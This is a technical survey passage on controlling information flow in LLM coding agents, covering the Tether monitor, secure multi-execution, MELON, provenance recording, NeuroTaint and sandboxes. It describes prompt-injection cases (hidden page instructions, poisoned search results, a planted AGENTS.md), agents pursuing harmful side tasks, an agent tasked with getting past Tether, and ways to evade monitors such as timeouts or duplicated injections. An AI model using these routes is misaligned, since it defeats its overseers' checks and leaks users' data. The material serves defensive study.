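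They also told an agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to get past Tether in a small artificial environment. In the earliest version, 40% of the attempts succeeded, and after two rounds of repairs, none did. The repairs changed Isolate's tracing, so a proof about the abstract policy would have been just as valid when 40% of the attempts were succeeding. The final result is encouraging, but it covers only ten tasks, and a second language model first discarded any action it judged to be outside Tether's scope.

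### Results on recorded sessions

For the main evaluation, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software work in environments with several running services. In some sessions the agent does only its assigned task, and in others it also pursues a harmful side task. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands before they run:

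| Monitor | Harmful sessions blocked | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy added | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

With either set of rules, Auto Mode missed harmful behaviour inside scripts, which fits the pattern in the ActPlane study. But with Tether's policy added, it raised fewer false alarms than Tether did.

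In 50 of the 74 false alarms, the agent edited a protected file without being asked to, often while installing a package. In seven, it contacted a host that the task hadn't mentioned. Sistla and colleagues consider both kinds of refusal reasonable, and a product could ask the user instead of refusing. In the other 17, the agent ran a broad search, such as `grep -r` over the whole disk, that happened to open secret files, and Tether couldn't determine whether the agent had used their contents. Only these 17, about 1% of the harmless sessions, come from the limits of system-call tracing.

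The perfect score on harmful sessions covers only sessions that Tether was built to handle. The researchers excluded sessions that relied on services they couldn't emulate and sessions they couldn't replay to the end. From the rest, they kept only the 344 in which every action ran in the foreground, could be captured by Isolate, and had effects covered by Tether's rules. The score is good evidence that the policy and the translation work together in those cases, but it doesn't estimate what share of all attacks Tether would stop.

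That scope excludes 28.2% of sessions on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena, where judging the agent's behaviour required inspecting the content of its work. For example, an agent might make a harmful change to code it has permission to edit. The system calls would look the same as those for a useful change, and no label would be out of place.

On LinuxArena, 36.3% of sessions used background processes and 71.5% used databases. Tether can block both with extra rules, but these also stop harmless uses, and Sistla and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for them. Since the rules affect most sessions, a team with similar work would probably find them too strict.

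The researchers also fitted the policy to the benchmarks. A language model proposed rules, and the researchers ran them on benchmark sessions and revised them until the proofs held and harmless work got through. They set each task's labels and permitted hosts from the description of the main task, without using information about the harmful one. But they report no results on sessions they hadn't used to revise the rules, so the 4.7% is probably optimistic for a new workplace. They note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to develop.

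Even a 4.7% false-alarm rate could be a burden, because real attacks are rare. If one session in a thousand were an attack, Tether would raise about 47 false alarms for every attack it stopped. People who approve dozens of harmless requests in a row may stop reading them carefully.

### Requests that Tether has already forwarded

Discarding the file layer does not undo changes on other computers. Suppose a script posts the status report, waits for the partner's reply and then tries to edit a protected system file. Tether has to forward the post before the reply can arrive. When it blocks the edit, it discards the script's local changes, but the partner still has the report. The agent may then run a corrected script and post the report twice.

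Tether can't avoid this by holding every request until the script ends, because many programs need a reply to continue, and the reply can determine what they do next. An invented reply would let the script carry on, but the trial would show how it behaves with false data. For scripts that use the network, Tether therefore checks each request as the script makes it, and only the file changes remain provisional.

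Data can also lose its label when it passes through a remote service. Under Tether's rules, uploading a file doesn't change the service's label. If the agent later downloads the same data, the new file gets the label that the policy assigned to the service in advance, so that label has to be restrictive enough for everything the service might hold. GAAP, the assistant with its own small language, handles this better because it keeps a record of what it has disclosed to whom.

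Encryption limits what the proxy can inspect. In the tests, the proxy decrypted HTTPS, the protocol for most web traffic, only for emulated services. Tether can still use the destination and the list of files the process has read, which is enough for rules based on labels. Rules that depend on the contents of a request would require the proxy to decrypt real traffic.

### Background processes, databases and shared memory

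A command can start a process that keeps running after the command has finished. Isolate pauses these processes, and Tether resumes or ends them according to the policy. But tracing stops when the original command exits, so Tether doesn't observe a process it has resumed. That process could wait for `customers.csv` to appear and then send it out. The policy can prevent this by forbidding background processes, but web developers often need one to run a test server.

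A database server usually starts before the agent's command and runs outside the disposable layer. If the command changes a customer's record, the server changes the real database, and Tether can't undo the change by discarding files. Tether also has no rules for tracking data through a query. A database that mixes public product descriptions with private addresses would have a single label, so either the descriptions would be treated as secret or the addresses as public. The stricter policy blocks connections to databases and access to their files, using a list of services and paths that someone has to maintain.

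Programs can also exchange data through shared memory or `io_uring`, a fast input and output interface in Linux. Neither uses the ordinary read and write calls that Isolate traces. Tether blocks access to both, so a program that needs either one fails.

Tracing can also fail by running out of time. Isolate uses the standard tool `strace`, which slows programs down considerably, and some of the replayed sessions timed out. The evaluation counted those sessions as allowed. This made little difference to the results, because the only harmful one timed out after Tether had blocked it. In real use, a timeout should count as a refusal, because otherwise an agent could escape the checks by running a slow command.

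Refusals can reveal information. Suppose a script reads the customer list and tries to send a message only if there are more than 1,000 customers. If Tether refuses the message, the reported failure reveals to the model that there are more than 1,000. Sistla and colleagues proved that a refused action leaves every label unchanged, so the context label doesn't reflect this disclosure unless another action raises it. They acknowledge that Tether, like other monitors of single runs, can't precisely guarantee noninterference.

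## Running the same code once per security level

Tether and ActPlane follow a single run of a script, but noninterference is a relation between runs. A harness can create the other run by starting a second copy of the script without the secrets and accepting public output only from that copy. The public output then cannot depend on the secrets, whatever the code does. But a script that needs a secret to compute its public output may produce a wrong answer instead of an error.

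### Shadow executions and secure multi-execution

*Preventing Information Leaks through Shadow Executions* (Capizzi, Longo and colleagues, 2008), the forerunner of this method, dealt with desktop programs that contact their makers' servers, for example to check for updates. It replaced such a program with two copies. The private copy gets the user's data but cannot send anything over the network, while the public copy gets harmless substitutes for that data and handles the network communication. In tests of a Windows prototype, programs kept working with acceptable overhead.

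In 2010, Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, extended the idea to any finite set of labels and proved that it works. Secure multi-execution starts one copy of the program for each label ℓ and follows three rules:

1. The copy at ℓ can write only to outputs labelled ℓ. The system discards everything else it tries to write.
2. The copy gets real data from inputs labelled ℓ or lower. For any other input it gets a fixed default, such as an empty file.
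3. If reading an input has a side effect, such as asking the user to confirm something, only the copy at that input's own label does it. Copies at higher labels wait and reuse the answer.

Algehed and Flanagan (2020), in *Transparent IFC Enforcement*, condense the first two rules into a formula. If x is the labelled input of a program p, then x↓ℓ is the part of x labelled ℓ or lower, and @ℓ selects the outputs labelled ℓ:

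ME[p](x) = the union, over all labels ℓ, of p(x↓ℓ)@ℓ

To prove noninterference, take two inputs x and y that agree on everything labelled ℓ or lower. Then x↓ℓ and y↓ℓ are identical, so a deterministic program p produces the same output from both. The proof relies only on p being deterministic, so it covers skipped assignments, compiled libraries and code that nobody has read.

Devriese and Piessens prove a stronger guarantee that also covers termination and timing, measured in program steps. It requires the system to finish the copies with lower labels first, so the public copy never waits for the secret one. A harness can therefore, without revealing anything secret, tell the model whether the public copy finished or crashed. This closes the leak in which 128 runs reveal a 128-bit key, as long as the secret copy's outcome stays secret.

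If a program already satisfies noninterference, including for termination, then secure multi-execution provably preserves the outputs of any run that finishes normally. For example, a script that counts the customers for a local log can still post its usual status report. A rule against sending anything after reading secret data would have blocked that report.

### Two runs of summarise.py

Suppose the company has 1,200 customers, and the harness runs each version of `summarise.py` twice, giving each copy its own disposable file layer. The public copy gets the real `status.txt` and an empty `customers.csv`. The secret copy gets both real files but has no network access. The agent posts the public copy's report, and the secret copy's report stays inside the company.

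| Version | What the public copy does | What leaves the company |
|---|---|---|
| Status-only | Writes the usual report | The usual report |
| Copying | Finds no rows to paste | The status report without customer data |
| Branching | Counts zero lines and adds nothing | The status report without "Priority: high", however many customers there are |
| Self-posting | Sends the empty file to the address from the web page | An empty file to the attacker, and the usual report to the partner |

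Policy 1 holds in all four cases. The self-posting version still breaks Policy 2, because hiding the customer list does not control where the script sends data.

Now suppose the company wants the report to include the line "We serve 1,200 customers". The public copy counts an empty file, so the partner reads "We serve 0 customers". A monitor would have blocked the post and returned an error, but this report looks normal and is false. A missing file would be a safer default than an empty one, because the script would probably crash and the agent would notice.

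Devriese and Piessens suggest warning the user when the secret copy would have sent something different. The warning depends on the secret, so it should go only to someone who is allowed to see the customer list. Publishing the real number requires declassification, which Rafnsson and Sabelfeld added to the method in *Secure Multi-Execution*.

The theorem also assumes that the program's text contains no secrets. If the model read the customer list before writing the script, it could write 1,200 into the code, and the public copy would print it. The harness therefore has to treat the script as another labelled input and run only the copies whose labels are at least as restrictive as the script's. LLMbda's rule for generated code serves the same purpose.

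### Four labels, four copies

Covering both policies takes one copy for each label in the two-by-two lattice:

| Copy | `status.txt` | `customers.csv` | Partner's web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| (public, trusted) | Real | Default | Default |
| (secret, trusted) | Real | Real | Default |
| (public, untrusted) | Real | Default | Real |
| (secret, untrusted) | Real | Real | Real |

This arrangement can enforce Policy 2 if the model wrote the script before reading the page and the script opens the saved page as data. The harness takes the recipient's address from the (public, trusted) copy and the report's text from the (public, untrusted) copy, so an address hidden in the page can't become the recipient. In the original example, the model wrote the script after reading the page, so the script is untrusted and the two trusted copies have nothing to run. The address then has to come from the user's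 request some other way.

Devriese and Piessens measured the time and memory needed to run two copies of the same code in SpiderMonkey, Mozilla's JavaScript engine. Running one copy after the other took about twice as long as a single run on most benchmarks. Running them in parallel on two processor cores added 2% to 25% to the time and 50% to 100% to the memory. One artificial benchmark ran faster than normal, because the two copies could wait for different inputs and outputs at the same time.

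### What extra runs can enforce

*Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* (Ngo, Massacci and colleagues, 2015) works out which policies a mechanism can enforce if it may run extra copies of a program on different inputs. The mechanism can change inputs and outputs but can't inspect the code. It must make every program comply with the policy and leave the behaviour of compliant programs unchanged.

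A policy can be enforced this way only if every violation shows up in some finite set of finite runs. Such a policy is enforceable if at least one program satisfies it and an algorithm can decide whether a given set of runs already rules out compliance. Noninterference meets these conditions and needs just one extra run, on the same input with the secrets removed. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the mechanism only ensures that the outputs it releases are secure, without deciding whether the original program was secure.

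Correcting outputs can be difficult for other policies. Suppose a policy requires opposite answers to inputs 0 and 1, and a program always answers 0. A mechanism that compares the two original answers and corrects whichever run is in progress would change both to 1, which still breaks the policy. Ngo and colleagues avoid this by putting the inputs in a fixed order and comparing each answer with the corrected answers to earlier inputs.

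Their results assume that programs are deterministic and respond to every input in finite time, which a model-written script may not do. They also provide little information about the computation required, which grows quickly with the number of labels. If a company must keep the data of n customers separate, there are 2ⁿ combinations of customers whose data a result might draw on. With ten customers, a script that reads all their files needs up to 1,024 copies.

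Algehed and Flanagan prove that no black-box mechanism can avoid this exponential growth if it must also leave secure programs unchanged. A faster mechanism would have to leave some combination of labels untested. They construct a leaking program that looks like one of two harmless programs in every test the mechanism performs. Because the mechanism must preserve the outputs of harmless programs, it lets the leak through.

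They show that any secure mechanism that preserves harmless programs, even one that reads the code, can be turned into a form of multi-execution with only polynomial extra time. Inspecting the code can therefore save time only by showing which copies are unnecessary. They conjecture that no mechanism can do this efficiently for all programs. But the growth hardly matters with two or four labels, and many agent policies need no more than that.

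### Faceted values

Most of a script does the same thing in every copy. Austin and Flanagan, who developed the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, proposed faceted values to avoid repeating that work. The program runs once, and a variable that depends on a secret holds two values, one for readers who may see the secret and one for everyone else. Here the customer count would be

count = ⟨1,200 for secret readers, 0 for public readers⟩

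When the script tests whether the count exceeds 1,000, the interpreter runs both branches and stores two versions of the report. Code that does not depend on the count runs only once. When the agent posts the report, the interpreter sends the public version.

Faceted values need an interpreter that understands these pairs. A compiled library or a separate program expects an ordinary number, so the interpreter has to call it once for each value, and the repeated calls make side effects a problem again. Faceted values are also not always faster than running whole copies. In *Secure multi-execution through static program transformation*, Barthe, Crespo and colleagues (2012) instead rewrite a program to carry out the separate executions itself. They built prototypes for JavaScript and a small part of Python.

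### Applying it to an agent

The easiest way to apply this to a coding agent is to run only its scripts twice. The model writes a script once, and the harness runs the saved file in two containers. This adds no model calls, and it works for any language or library because the public container lacks the secret files.

The guarantee then depends on controlling everything that enters and leaves each container, including databases, environment variables and network services. As with Tether, an unlabelled copy of the customer list can leak if unlabelled files count as public, so it is safer to include only files that someone has explicitly marked as public. A missing label then causes a failed script or a poor report instead of a leak.

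Duplicating the whole agent, including the model, would also prevent label creep from blocking the public copy's posts, because the secret copy could read customer records without making the public copy's context more restrictive. But this raises three difficulties.

Language models are partly random, so the two copies may choose different steps even before either has read a secret. The public copy still can't leak secrets, because it never receives them, although Devriese and Piessens leave a formal proof for random programs to future work. The copies can also get out of sync, for example if the secret copy waits for a reply to a request that the public copy never made. Treating a model call as an input with a side effect would help while the copies' prompts are the same, because the secret copy could reuse the public copy's response.

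Actions that cannot be undone are a bigger risk. The rules allow only one copy to make a payment, so it happens once. But if the amount comes from a confidential invoice, the public copy will pay an amount based on default data. The harness could compare the two copies before paying, but any delay or refusal that depends on the comparison could reveal something about the invoice.

The third difficulty is the cost of extra model calls. Two copies of an agent need about twice as many calls as one, and four copies need about four times as many, unless the copies can share responses.

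### MELON: comparing two runs to detect an attack

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, run the model twice for a different purpose, to detect prompt injection. Their reasoning is that if the agent would take the same action without the user's request, the action probably came from instructions in the data. Before each action, MELON does the following:

1. It gets the model's next tool calls as usual but does not carry them out yet.
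2. It queries the model again with the same tool results, replacing the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the text and following any instructions in it.
3. It adds the tool calls from this masked run to a list, because the masked run may reach an injected instruction earlier than the normal run does.
4. It compares the normal run's calls with the list and stops the agent if any pair is similar enough.

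Zhu and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero and tested four standard attacks on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, the results were:

| Measure | No defence | MELON | MELON, repeating the user's request after each tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 80.4% | 68.0% | 76.3% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 69.1% | 58.8% | 68.7% |
| Attacks that succeeded, average | 16.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

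MELON roughly doubled the cost of model calls and raised false alarms on 9.3% of harmless tasks. In every false alarm, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as paying a bill from a file. Zhu and colleagues consider such requests genuine security risks, but they are also part of ordinary work. LLMbda handles them with explicit endorsement.

Of 66 examined attacks that MELON missed across three models, 73% achieved their aim through the agent's written answer, which MELON does not check. A coding agent's tool calls would probably be hard to compare, because the normal run might hide the injected action inside a script such as `summarise.py` while the masked run performs it directly. For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, so it can't enforce a rule about what data a message may contain.

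Using two runs for detection is weaker than secure multi-execution because the run exposed to the dangerous input still produces the real output. Devriese and Piessens make a similar criticism of TightLip, a Linux system that runs a second process without the confidential data and compares the two processes' system calls. Once the calls differ, further comparison is of little use, and TightLip has to treat everything the original process writes as sensitive. Secure multi-execution needs no comparison because the public output comes from a copy that never receives the secret.

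MELON also removes the user's trusted request and keeps the untrusted page, which is the reverse of what secure multi-execution would do to protect integrity. To guarantee that the page can't influence a sensitive action, a system would take that action from a run that includes the request but not the page. CaMeL's privileged model works in much this way, and it also can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what a page contains.

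Zhu and colleagues do give a mathematical bound for a version that uses n different neutral tasks and averages the results. If attacks have an average similarity score of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, with μ above θ, then

probability of missing an attack ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.03%. But it assumes that the n comparisons are independent, although they all use the same tool results, and that the attacker can't lower μ. An injection can lower μ by behaving differently when the user's request is missing.

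*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) later confirmed this weakness. Its automated attacks, which adapted to the defence, succeeded 76% of the time against MELON with Llama-3.3-70B, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how MELON worked. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out that a test with a masked request can miss an injection that takes effect only when the user makes a particular request. They also generated variants of 40 AgentDojo office cases and found successful attacks that the original cases had not revealed, so a low attack success rate on the standard benchmark is weak evidence of safety.

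## Provenance records and tracing influence through the model

A provenance record stores the history of a piece of data, which a label omits. After a leak, an investigator can follow the record backwards to find where the data came from, or forwards to find where else it went. The record does not block calls by itself, but a monitor can check it before a call, as PACE does.

### Provenance as a graph

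*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes CamFlow, which builds provenance records inside the Linux kernel. The records are graphs with nodes for data (such as files and network packets), processes, and the people on whose behalf the processes run. Edges record, for example, that a process used one file and generated another.

Each time a file or process takes in new information, CamFlow adds a node to its provenance graph for the new state. If an agent runs `summarise.py`, edits it and runs it again, the graph distinguishes the two versions and links each to the report it produced. The harness still has to save both versions so that someone can read the code later.

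A system can compute labels from a complete graph:

label(x) = join of the labels of all sources with a path to x

A system can't reconstruct the provenance graph from labels alone, because a label (secret, untrusted) doesn't identify which secret or web page was involved. This matters when someone corrects a label late. Suppose the company discovers next month that `status.txt` named a customer. With a graph, it can find every file derived from that note. A system that kept only labels would have marked those files as public, with no record that they came from the note.

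Searches slow down as the graph grows, so CamFlow can also attach taints to files and processes for quick policy decisions. Recording everything increased the time to compile the Linux kernel by 2% and the running time of a simulated mail server by 11%, and it reduced the throughput of one database operation by 22%.

Users can save storage by recording only selected files or events, but Pasquier and colleagues warn that the record is then incomplete. Users need a record of every flow out of a secret to establish where it went, and of every flow into a report to establish whether it is trustworthy.

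### Dependency explosion

A kernel recorder, like a process label, treats each output as dependent on everything the process has read so far. In a program that runs for hours, this links almost every output to almost every input, a problem known as dependency explosion.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes an attack whose source could not be identified from the audit log. Over 29 minutes, a user received 14 emails and visited 11 websites. One email contained a link to a malicious program, which the user downloaded and ran. The log linked the downloaded file to the Firefox process, but Firefox had 225 network connections, and any of them could have been the source. Choosing the connection closest in time would have identified Google as the source.

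Provenance graphs are harder to manage in larger systems. According to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025), a graph can have more than a million edges, while technical managers in a survey put the manageable number at about 10 to 100.

Lee and colleagues' remedy, BEEP, splits a process into units of work. Most long-running programs have a loop that waits for an event, handles it and waits again, and BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a unit. An output then depends only on the inputs to its own unit and on any units that passed data to that unit. In Firefox, for example, one unit loads a page and another writes the download to disk, so BEEP also has to detect the queue that connects them.

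All 94 long-running programs that Lee and colleagues examined had such loops. In the Firefox case, BEEP reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23 and identified the right email. Across three attacks, its graphs were about 41 times smaller on average. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4%.

BEEP finds the loops and connections by observing training runs, so it can miss a connection that never occurs in those runs. *MPI* avoids training runs by having people annotate a program's high-level tasks.

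### A unit of work for an agent

An agent's harness also runs a loop, in which each cycle is a model call and the resulting tool call. Splitting the session by cycle lets a cautious investigator rule out few dependencies, because the agent's prompt accumulates and most cycles depend on all the earlier ones. Loop-based units work for a browser because one page usually has little effect on the next.

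A better boundary is a point where the model starts with a fresh context, such as a new session or a subagent that receives only selected material. *ProPatrol* (2018) bases units on user activity, such as reading one email. AgentLoupe's labels, which start afresh at each independent prompt, mark similar units. A second user request in the same conversation is a weak boundary because the old pages are still in the prompt.

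The links between units matter because files can carry instructions from one unit to another. In a test by Bao and colleagues, one session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for agents. A later session loaded the file and, when the user made an ordinary request, ran a command the user had not asked for. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the label on the file.

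### The graph for summarise.py

The harness's log contains the web page, the model's script and the command `python summarise.py`, but not the files that Python opened. A kernel log contains those files but not the conversation that led to the script. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that observes both an agent's encrypted model traffic and its system calls. With both kinds of record, the graph for the copying version would look like this, with arrows in the direction of data flow:

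```
user's request ─┐
partner's page ─┴─> model ──> summarise.py ─┐
status.txt ─────────────────────────────────┤
customers.csv ──────────────────────────────┴─> python ──> report.txt

report.txt ──> posting command ──> partner's site
```

After an incident, an investigator could use the graph as follows:

| Question | Answer from the graph |
|---|---|
| Which script wrote the report? | The version of `summarise.py` that Python read |
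| Could customer data have reached the partner? | Yes for the copying and branching versions, because a path exists; no for the status-only version |
| Did the report reveal anything about the customers? | Unknown, because a script that counts the customers and discards the count has the same graph |
| Where else could the list have gone? | Every file and address reachable from `customers.csv`, including the attacker's address in the self-posting version |
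| Did the partner's page cause the leak? | Unknown, because the page has a path to the script even if the model ignored it |

If the recorder covers every channel, a missing path in the provenance record rules out a flow, while a path shows only that a flow was possible.

Provenance tools differ in what they record. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder for agents' processes and ordinary files that added 0.2% to 3.5% to running time. It can connect a script to a file that an unrelated program reads later, but it doesn't record network traffic, so it would miss a message that the script itself sent to the attacker.

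Agent-Warden also adds an edge from a child process to its parent when the child exits, whether or not the child returned any data. This keeps short-lived helper programs in the record. The rule would link the customer list to every later command in the session, because the script reads the list and exits, the list's influence passes to the harness, and the harness starts the next command. This would cover the two-command leak in which the absence of `small.flag` reveals the size of the customer base, but it would also bring back the dependency explosion.

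Investigators also need to know that nobody altered the record. If an agent's scripts can write to the log, a malicious script could delete its own traces. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works and found that they rarely reported logs that reveal tampering. Gaps in the record also need careful handling. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds graphs of tool-call arguments, and when it can't identify a source, it labels that source unknown and treats it as adversarial.

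### Influence that passes through the model

The table's last question is hard to answer because any influence the page has on the script passes through the model. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from material that influenced it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion, so checking the sources the agent cites might not reveal the note's effect.

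*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two forms of influence that ordinary taint tracking misses. In one, hidden instructions on a web page lead an agent to rewrite a confidential patient note in polished language and include it in a memo. The memo reveals the diagnosis without copying the note's wording. In the other, a poisoned search result leads an agent to upload its results to an attacker's site before running any code. None of the search result's text has to appear in the upload, because that text affected only the agent's choice of tool.

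Their system, NeuroTaint, looks for such influence in logs of completed runs:

1. A developer lists the tools that count as sources, such as web search, and those that count as sinks, such as sending email.
2. NeuroTaint builds a graph of the tool calls. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores its source labels alongside it and restores them when the agent retrieves it, even in a later session.
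3. For each sink call, NeuroTaint compares the call's arguments with the text of every source that has a path to it. It applies four tests in order, from the most exact to the most general:
   - It looks for a random marker that it added to the source's text during the run.
   - It measures the longest common subsequence as a share of the shorter text, with a usual threshold of 0.15.
   - It compares the meanings of the two texts using embeddings, numerical representations of text, with a usual threshold of 0.60.
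   - It repeats the comparison of meaning on small pieces of the source, in case an injection occupies only one paragraph of a long page.
4. If all four tests fail, NeuroTaint replaces the source's text with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint reports an influence on the decision.

For `summarise.py`, NeuroTaint could connect the partner's page to the script if saving a file counted as a sink. But it would miss Python reading `customers.csv`, which happens inside the shell call and never appears in the tool log. A developer could label every shell call conservatively, but this would lose as much detail as a worst-case contract does. A kernel recorder would capture the read, so the two kinds of record complement each other.

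### Results on TaintBench

To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, the source is supposed to influence the sink. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini and took the majority verdict. For comparison, they used a detector based on FIDES:

| Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All with influence: correctly flagged | 187 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
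| Influence only on the decision: correctly flagged | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Influence across sessions or agents: correctly flagged | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| All without influence: wrongly flagged | 16 of 200 | 106 of 200 |
| Without influence, but on a similar topic: wrongly flagged | 14 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

NeuroTaint did much better overall, but the comparison is not a fair test of FIDES as a defence. FIDES treats possible influence as real, because a missed flow would break its guarantee, and TaintBench counts the resulting extra flags as errors. The baseline's misses are also surprising, because in Costa and colleagues' design every call inherits the label of the planner's whole history, which should cover influence on a decision within one session. The baseline flagged nothing in four frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. This suggests a problem with how it was adapted to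 them.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in NeuroTaint. It flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output was merely on a similar topic to the source. That is a small sample, but such overlap is common in ordinary work. For example, a page about how to lay out status reports will probably share wording with an honest status report.

The audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per execution unit. It happens after the run, so it doesn't delay the agent, but it also can't stop the call. It can help a company find the source of a leak and check whether the same page affected other sessions.

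When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent, NeuroTaint flagged only 54.7% of the scenarios meant to contain influence. Some of that drop occurred because the stronger model ignored the attack, so there was no influence to detect. TaintBench labels the intended scenario rather than each actual run, so the figure doesn't separate attacks the model ignored from influence NeuroTaint missed.

### When an estimate replaces a guarantee

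NeuroTaint's last step resembles the comparison of two runs in the definition of noninterference, but it tries one replacement for each source, while noninterference covers every possible change to the untrusted input. NeuroTaint also doesn't have to rerun the agent, because its published prompt has a model predict what the agent would have done. The model supplies its own confidence score, which Cai and colleagues say is not a calibrated probability.

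An attacker could exploit this design by placing the same instruction to upload a file on two web pages. NeuroTaint removes one page at a time, and the remaining page is still enough to cause the upload. The judge could correctly answer "yes, the agent would still do this" both times, and NeuroTaint would clear both pages. The judge also reads the original history, including the attacker's text, so an injection could try to convince it that the user asked for the upload. *AttriGuard* (2026), which describes a related defence, warns that attribution based on plausibility is easy to manipulate.

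These weaknesses matter more when a monitor uses the verdict to remove a label than when an investigator treats it as a lead to check. Once the label is removed, every missed influence could become a leak.

### Labels for sessions and memory items

Long-term memory creates a strong incentive to remove labels. AgentKernel, the control layer that Zou and colleagues propose, has to decide what label to give each item that an agent remembers from a session. Their example is a session with three sources:

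- a user preference, labelled (public, trusted)
- a private email, labelled (secret, trusted)
- an excerpt from a web page, labelled (public, untrusted)

If every remembered item gets the session's label, all of them become (secret, untrusted), including the user's harmless preference. AgentKernel instead labels each item separately:

1. It divides the conversation into segments with known sources.
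2. It extracts possible memory items.
3. It determines which segments support each item.
4. It searches for the least restrictive labels under which the item is still valid, within a set tolerance.
5. It keeps all the minimal labels it finds, without joining them.

The preference can then stay (public, trusted). If either the email or the web page alone is enough to support a fact, the fact can keep (secret, trusted) and (public, untrusted) as alternative labels.

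Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this allows false negatives, which a session label avoids. An attacker could blur the boundary between two segments so that text from a web page appears to come from the user, giving the resulting item too permissive a label. They describe reliable segmentation as an open problem and have not yet published formal proofs of their guarantees.

Even perfect segmentation would leave a gap, because the third step checks for support rather than influence. A web page could lead the model to remember one fact from the private email and ignore another. The email fully supports the chosen fact, so AgentKernel could label that fact trusted even though an attacker influenced the choice through an implicit flow in the model.

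AgentKernel's second line of defence restricts the files and network addresses each tool can reach. But it calculates those restrictions partly from the same labels, so a wrong label can loosen them. The agent's overall permissions still set an upper limit. If those permissions include posting to the partner's site, they won't stop the agent from posting a customer record that AgentKernel has mislabelled as public.

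## Compartments and the controlled release of results

AgentKernel can mislabel a customer record because it has to estimate where each remembered item came from. A compartment avoids such estimates by limiting what a program can reach. It is a sandbox that holds only the files and services needed for one job. Any code may run inside, and the harness doesn't try to follow data there. Everything that comes out gets the same label:

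label(every output) = join of the labels of everything put in, including the code

The rule is safe because an output can depend only on what was inside the compartment. A process's label rises as the process reads files, but the harness sets a compartment's label before the code starts, so the system doesn't need to monitor individual reads.

### What a boundary can enforce

A compartment without a network connection can't send anything over the network, whatever code runs in it. The boundary also covers every process that code starts, so a background process stays confined after the command that started it has finished.

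A script could also have effects indirectly, by leaving behind a file that another program later runs outside the compartment, such as a Git hook, which Git runs automatically. The output label therefore has to stay on every file that leaves the compartment, and the harness has to check the label before anything uses the file.

A boundary treats everything inside it the same way. It can't allow a script to count the customers but stop it from copying their names, or allow the partner's page to influence a report's layout but not its recipient. It also can't make a script run its tests before building a release. Enforcing such policies requires smaller compartments or a check on what comes out.

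### One compartment or two

If the harness runs `summarise.py` in one compartment that holds `status.txt` and `customers.csv` and has no network, every output is labelled (secret, untrusted). Alternatively, the harness can run the script in a public compartment that holds only `status.txt`. Work that needs the customer list then goes into a second compartment, and its results stay inside the company. In both cases, trusted code outside the compartments takes the address from the user's request and posts the report if the report's label allows it.

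| Version of `summarise.py` | One compartment | Public compartment of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Status-only | The report is secret, so posting it needs approval | The report is (public, untrusted), and the harness posts it |
| Copying | The report is secret and stays inside | The script can't find the customer list and fails |
| Branching | The report is secret and stays inside | The script can't find the customer list and fails |
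| Self-posting | The script can't send anything | The script has no list to send and no network |

Both arrangements enforce both policies, but only the pair allows the harmless report to be released without approval. The pair also makes errors easier to handle. An error message from the public compartment contains no secrets, so the agent can read it and repair the script without making its own context secret.

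Secure multi-execution also runs a script without the secrets, but every copy runs the same code. With compartments, the model can write a separate public script that doesn't need the customer list. The model can propose a split, but trusted code or a person has to choose which files each compartment gets, because a model that has read an attacker's page might request the customer list.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that can build such splits from shell pipelines, with different limits for each stage. In its example, the first stage reads a private file and passes the text to a second, which converts it to capitals. The second stage can't open the file, but it receives the file's full contents. If it also had network access, it could send them out without breaking either stage's rules. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock limits what each stage can do but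 doesn't control what the pipe carries. To enforce Policy 1, the harness would have to add labels and give the second stage the first stage's label.

### How current sandboxes build the boundary

Sandlock needs neither administrator rights nor a container image. It has the kernel enforce every rule that can be set in advance, such as which folders a command may read. It does this with Landlock, which restricts access to files and network ports, and seccomp, which filters system calls. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks the rest, such as whether a connection's destination is on the allowed list. A program could change the address between the check and the connection, so the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. Sandlock refuses any operation it can't check safely.

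*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a sandbox that gives each agent a copy-on-write version of the project. The agent can edit and test there without approval, but a person must approve the changes before the agent merges them into the real project. Git hooks and build scripts need separate approval, because other programs may run them later outside the sandbox. API keys never enter the sandbox. Programs get a placeholder, and a proxy inserts the real key only into requests whose host, method and path match a rule.

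Both systems are fast:

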